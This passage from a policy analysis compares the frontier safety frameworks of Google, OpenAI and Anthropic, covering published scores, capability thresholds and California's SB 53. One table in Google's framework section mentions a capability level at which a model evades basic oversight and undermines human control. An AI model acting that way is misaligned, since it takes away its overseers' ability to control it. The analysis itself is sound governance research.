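Few people have time to follow every promise. Published scores are quicker to read, but the two recent sets mostly reflect voluntary policies.

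*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by researchers at SaferAI in December 2025, is the more detailed of the two. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they gave a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggested improvements. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

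The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. If there were only two equally weighted criteria, a company scoring 80% and 0% would average 40%, and one scoring 0% and 60% would average 30%. A company that copied the better practice on each would average 70%. Across the real criteria, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
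|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

At least one company had already made each commitment counted in the ceiling, which is good evidence against the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy established practice from other industries. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, for instance, while the median company scored zero. Copying one another would help companies less with risk analysis, where their best practices combined reached only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

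The researchers based these scores on whether companies' documents contained commitments, without judging their quality. They warn that a document may not reflect what a company does. A company could raise its score by adding promises it didn't intend to keep.

The study scored the voluntary policies. OpenAI's FGF didn't exist yet, and Anthropic published the FCF only that month. Anthropic's 34% was for version 2.2 of the RSP, which it rewrote two months after the study, so the score is out of date even for its voluntary policy. The FGF's hedged wording would probably show similar weaknesses under the same criteria.

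The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded each company in each domain, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. In the safety frameworks domain, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−.

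The index gives each company one framework grade, so it can't show whether a company's compliance framework is better or worse than its voluntary policy. Its recommendations concern the voluntary policies. The institute urges Anthropic to restore the pause commitments it weakened in RSP 3.0, and it urges OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, whose role OpenAI sets out in the PF. OpenAI had published the FGF only six days before the index's evidence cut-off.

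The grades also depend on more than the text of a framework. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− for safety frameworks without having published one, which the institute attributes largely to China's regulations. xAI, which has published a framework, received a D. The index helps readers judge a company's general approach, but they need the documents themselves to find out what a company has promised or whether it must keep that promise.

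### Detail and verification

According to SaferAI's researchers, vague commitments prevent outsiders from predicting a company's decisions, judging whether its planned response is adequate, and telling whether it kept its word. These three abilities would be good tests of whether a compliance framework is detailed enough. The FGF's promise to document why a model's risks are acceptable would let at least an investigator with access to company records check whether OpenAI kept its word. But the promise does little to help outsiders predict OpenAI's decisions or judge its planned response, because they can't tell in advance what OpenAI would accept.

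*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, predicts that California's early choices, including how much detail it wants in frameworks, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The report treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, which works only if companies disclose enough for someone to check. It calls on California to strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating AI systems, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

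A precise framework would let outsiders spot contradictions between a company's promises and its published results, but it wouldn't help them detect a test that the company had misreported consistently. To verify the results, someone needs access to the company's records or to the model itself.

Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the state had passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification could help readers tell a serious audit from a superficial one, though it would come more than two years after companies began publishing frameworks under SB 53.

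Money may be a harder problem than certification. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used credits that OpenAI paid for, and Stan put the cost of one investigation at $400,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Few nonprofits could easily afford that for every serious incident. An investigation that relies on a company's credits can still be sound, but the company gains some influence over whether the next one happens. A public fund, or a rule that companies must provide access at their own expense, would reduce that dependence.

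The supply of experts is also limited. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries of internal risk. The report discloses all three moves. The state needs people who can judge the quality of those summaries, and it has to recruit from the same small field as the companies that write them.

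## Whether one document would serve better

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document to comply with the law. Google instead revised its existing Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), publishing version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The FSF is the best available test of the single-document approach, but an imperfect one because Google doesn't state which laws the document is meant to satisfy.

### How Google's framework works

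Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on capability levels at which a model could lead to serious harm if nobody added safeguards. The older "Critical Capability Levels" concern "severe" harm. In version 3.1 Google added "Tracked Capability Levels", which concern harm that is "significant" but not severe. In shortened form, the levels are:

| Risk | Tracked level (significant harm) | Critical level (severe harm) | Recommended security at the critical level |
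|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks | Helps the same people enough to add to the harm Google would expect without generative AI | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | None | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | Level 2+ |
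| AI research and misalignment | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can replace any Google team that improves AI capabilities at about the same cost | Level 3 for acceleration, level 4 for replacement |

The security levels follow RAND's scale, except that level 2+ is Google's own. It adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with measures such as background checks and dedicated insider risk teams.

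Google assesses a model in five steps:

1. **Risk identification.** Google works out which risks its models could create and writes specific scenarios for them.
2. **Inherent risk assessment.** Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, testers compare its abilities with the levels, leaving safeguards aside. Alert thresholds, set slightly below the critical levels, warn that a model may cross one before the next assessment.
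3. **Risk mitigation.** Google secures the model's weights and adds safeguards such as monitoring. It may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches a level.
4. **Residual risk assessment.** Google tests the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. At a critical level it also writes a safety case, an argument that a reviewer can assess for why the severe risks are now acceptable.
5. **Risk acceptance.** If the model has reached a level, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release.

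The rules for the last step are fairly permissive. Google automatically treats a model that reaches none of the levels as acceptable. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google requires safeguards for external release but not for use by its own staff, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders. The rules on AI research and misalignment also cover "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research.

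Google can also take competitors into account. If similar public models have few safeguards, it may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. It can also use less security than recommended if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allows a similar argument about added risk, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on that argument. Google doesn't name anyone who must approve its use of such arguments.

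The governance section is three sentences long. Google writes that it has clearly allocated responsibilities and a "comprehensive internal governance structure" that includes legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at GovAI, points out that the section omits who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a release, and what happens when internal teams disagree.

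### The tracked levels and California's threshold

The tracked levels may bring the FSF closer to SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. This is an inference, because Google doesn't mention California's threshold or give figures for "significant" or "severe" harm. It says only that the new levels capture risks that may appear at lower capabilities.

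Suppose a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that would kill 60 people. If Google uses "severe" to mean thousands of deaths, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework, the model might not reach the critical level. It could still reach the new tracked level, in which case Google would have to assess the risk and apply safeguards before release.

Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks. Suppose a model could attack a bank without supervision and cause $5 billion in property damage. If Google's "severe" harm starts at $100 billion, the model wouldn't reach the cyber level. Unless it reached one of the levels for AI research and misalignment, Google would treat its risk as acceptable without further safeguards. California would treat a foreseeable and material risk of that attack as catastrophic. If "severe" starts at $1 billion, the two standards roughly agree.

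Readers can't tell which is right. The GovAI reviewer makes a related criticism of the two CBRN levels, which differ only in whether the harm is significant or severe. Google could fix this by giving a number for each level of harm.

### Whether the FSF is Google's framework under SB 53

Google probably treats its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, but it doesn't confirm this or name any statute in the document. The closest reference to one is a footnote on the wider discussion of safety frameworks, which links to Anthropic's announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF).

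Google appears to have had legal duties in mind when it wrote version 3.1 of its framework. It commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, explains when a modified model needs a new assessment, and covers risks from internal use, all subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to address. Google also promises an earlier review if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it, a promise that closely follows the EU Code of Practice. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the document now refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind", which would make sense if the whole company had to answer for the text.

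But Google's document doesn't fully match SB 53. The law requires a developer to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and Google mentions incidents only in passing, mostly as something to learn from after release. Google also lists the description of its governance as new in version 3.1, although the law has required one since 1 January. Version 3.0 may have covered governance less directly, or Google may have relied on another document until April. If neither is true, Google fell short of the law for three and a half months.

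If the FSF is the legal framework, SB 53 also required Google to justify any material changes in version 3.1 within 30 days. The changelog lists six changes but gives a reason for only one, the stronger security standard. The main text briefly explains the tracked levels. According to the GovAI reviewer, version 3.1 was the first that Google published without a press release. Google's explanations might be enough for the act, but Anthropic explained its February revision of the voluntary RSP in far more detail.

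"Single document" here means a single public document. Google signed the EU Code, which requires it to give the AI Office an unredacted version of its framework, and that version may contain more than the public one.

### Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft

It is unclear whether the other large American developers use one document or two. METR counts Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft among the twelve companies with published safety policies. Its index omits Anthropic's FCF, so the lack of an entry there doesn't show that these four have no separate compliance framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but each of these could be the company's only document or one of two.

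It is also uncertain which of these companies SB 53 covers. Brookings estimated that the law applied to five to eight companies, including Meta and Microsoft, but also wrote that no existing model had reached the computing threshold, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices California still faces. The comparison of one document with two therefore rests on three companies.

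### The case for two documents

A company can experiment more freely in a voluntary policy. Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its threshold for automated research because it was hard to apply, and companies often can't know in advance whether a new approach will work. If the policy were also the legal framework, a failed experiment could lead to a lawsuit and a penalty. Legal liability might also make companies less candid. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote the RSP partly because the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. A possible penalty would discourage such declarations further.

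However, a company doesn't need a second document to publish an ambition. It can label a passage as a goal or a recommendation, and missing a goal doesn't break a promise. In the FSF, for example, Google recommends level 4 security for models that can replace its AI research teams, but says the whole field would have to adopt it. Anthropic words its Roadmap goals and industry recommendations just as carefully, so they would create fairly little legal risk even in the FCF.

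Labels protect a developer less than a separate document does, because the Attorney General could argue that a statement labeled a "goal" was really a commitment. A cautious lawyer might want to delete such a goal. Still, a second document's legal protection matters most for the firm promises in a voluntary policy, and those are the promises the public has most reason to want enforced.

A second document also lets a company define harm differently for each purpose. Using SB 53's lower threshold throughout the RSP could draw attention away from the worst risks. But one document can contain two thresholds, and Google already uses two levels of harm. It could define "significant" harm by California's figures, reserve "severe" for much larger disasters, and apply stricter safeguards to severe harm.

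Speed of revision is a weaker argument for separate documents, since a company needs no permission to change its legal framework. The law hasn't visibly slowed Google's revisions of the FSF. The first three versions appeared in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025, and the fourth about seven months later.

### The case for one document

SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said it would make the voluntary safety commitments of major AI companies enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and others already followed, and gave the RSP as its first example. Three months later, it published the FCF and kept the RSP voluntary. The act permits this, and the FCF makes some of Anthropic's practices binding. But someone who read the endorsement could reasonably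 have expected the RSP itself to become binding.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to add a compliance framework. The reviewer mentions an earlier post in which GovAI researchers argued that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need to separate their documents, but doesn't repeat their reasons. Their claim is easy to accept, since SB 53 doesn't require a second document. But a single document wouldn't necessarily contain better promises, and the reviewer finds Google's text lacking in several places where Anthropic has made more specific commitments.

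The main advantage of a single document is that the duty to comply covers a company's strongest promises. But making a promise binding may change little if nobody can check it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

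This objection is a good reason to want audits, but a single document would also help whistleblowers. If the RSP were Anthropic's legal framework, SB 53 would protect eligible employees who reported any breach of it to the Attorney General, even if the breach posed no specific and substantial danger. Reports of smaller breaches are useful because they can be early signs of a larger problem.

A more serious objection to a single document is that companies choose what to promise. If Anthropic had to put everything in one binding document, it might delete its firmest promises rather than accept liability for them. When a promise is voluntary, SB 53 still bans materially false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Employees, journalists and customers can also hold a company to a voluntary promise to some extent, but they can do much less if it never made the promise.

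A single document is also easier to follow, because readers don't have to work out which text contains a safeguard or notice that two definitions differ, as Anthropic's did for 16 days in July. Google weakens this benefit by not naming the laws that its FSF serves, which leaves readers to infer that the document is legally enforceable. OpenAI has two documents, but it states that its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) is its frontier AI framework under SB 53, so readers know which one is enforceable under that law. Google could solve the problem by adding one sentence that names the laws.

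### What the companies kept out of their binding texts

Both voluntary policies contain firm commitments that a lawyer would plausibly want to keep out of a legal framework:

| Voluntary commitment | Why a lawyer might object | In the compliance framework? |
|---|---|---|
| PF: halt development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | It could stop the company's most valuable project | No; the FGF explicitly forbids only deployment |
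| PF: safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use at a "High" cyber rating | OpenAI and its critics already dispute the wording | No |
| RSP: publish a Risk Report every three to six months that weighs benefits against risks | A missed deadline is easy to prove, and an admission of risk could become evidence in a lawsuit | Anthropic's public summaries of the FCF mention no such duty |
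| RSP: give at least 200 employees the unredacted report | The number is precise, and wide circulation makes leaks more likely | Anthropic's public summaries mention no such duty |
| RSP: delay development when Anthropic has a clear lead but no strong argument for safety | It could give up the lead | Anthropic's public summaries mention no such duty |

OpenAI is the clearer case, because it reused several of the PF's thresholds in the FGF but left out the duty to halt. OpenAI says that the FGF applies "relevant parts" of the PF's approach. That standard made the duty to halt easy to leave out, because SB 53 doesn't require it. Legal caution may also have been a reason, but there is no public evidence of OpenAI's motive.

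The public may have lost less from this than the table suggests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argued that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it handles the level of assurance required of safeguards. It also noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to "Critical" capabilities, a gap that became important with Astra. If the Preparedness Framework had been binding, the Attorney General could have asked whether OpenAI's controls satisfied the duty to halt. OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to define the required safeguards earlier, or to remove the duty before anyone could enforce it.

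Anthropic's Risk Reports are a better example of what a separate voluntary policy can add. GovAI's analysis of the RSP found that the information in the reports appears broadly consistent with what SB 53 requires developers to report confidentially to California every quarter. Since Anthropic has to do much of this work anyway, the RSP mainly makes more of it public. Anthropic could put the duty to publish in the FCF with little extra staff time, though it would take on more legal risk.

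### Whether Google's text is vaguer

Google's single document is vaguer than the voluntary policies on several important points, but not clearly vaguer than OpenAI's compliance framework:

| | Google's FSF | OpenAI's FGF | The voluntary policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | No figure | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage | PF: thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars; RSP: no figure |
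| Who accepts the risk | An unnamed "governance function" | Refers readers to the PF for detail | PF: the chief executive or a delegate; RSP: normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Written justification | Residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels | A record of why the risk is acceptable | RSP: a public Risk Report |
| Outside experts | "As needed" | "May" seek their input | RSP: outside review in defined cases; PF: when warranted and feasible |
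| Stopping development | Only if security is inadequate, in Google's own judgment | No explicit duty | PF: at "Critical"; RSP: under narrow competitive conditions |

The FSF is firmer than the FGF in places. Google must write a safety case before releasing a model at a critical level, and it must accept the remaining risk before some high-risk internal uses. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares the three companies' documents and finds Google's the most formalised as a risk-management procedure. But while Google specifies the order of its assessments in detail, it leaves open the important questions of who makes the decision and how much harm they may accept.

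An update to Google's Gemini shows how much the wording of a procedure can matter. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, the FSF committed Google to running evaluations whenever an update brought meaningful new capabilities, and more than doubling a reasoning score seems to qualify.

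Under Version 3.1, published two months later, Google must also believe that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. If Gallagher's description of the earlier rule is complete, this condition is new. It is sensible in one respect, since a model can get much better at abstract puzzles without becoming more useful for making weapons. But if the FSF is Google's legal framework, the condition makes Google's promise harder to enforce, because an outsider can observe a jump in test scores, while the Attorney General would need internal records to show what Google believed.

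This is some evidence, though not strong, that companies write more cautiously when the law can hold them to what they write, which is the main argument for two documents. Version 3.1 also introduced the tracked levels and the higher security standard, so Google added commitments while SB 53 was in force, and the GovAI reviewer considered the version an improvement overall. Google may also prefer to say less than Anthropic and OpenAI, with or without a law. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's experts graded Google's safety frameworks slightly below those of the other two companies.

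On balance, a single document would serve the public better if companies left their firm promises in it, but SB 53 gives them no reason to. Under the current law, forcing Anthropic and OpenAI to merge their documents could easily produce two more texts like Google's. The companies would do better to keep both documents and copy into the binding one the firm promises they are confident they can meet. Anthropic could start with its schedule for Risk Reports, which it controls entirely.

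California could also reduce the incentive to be vague by setting minimum standards for what every framework must contain. The state released next steps on mandatory safety standards on 18 November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards eventually required every developer to name who can block a release, for example, Google would have to fill the largest gap in its governance section, and OpenAI could no longer leave that detail to the PF.
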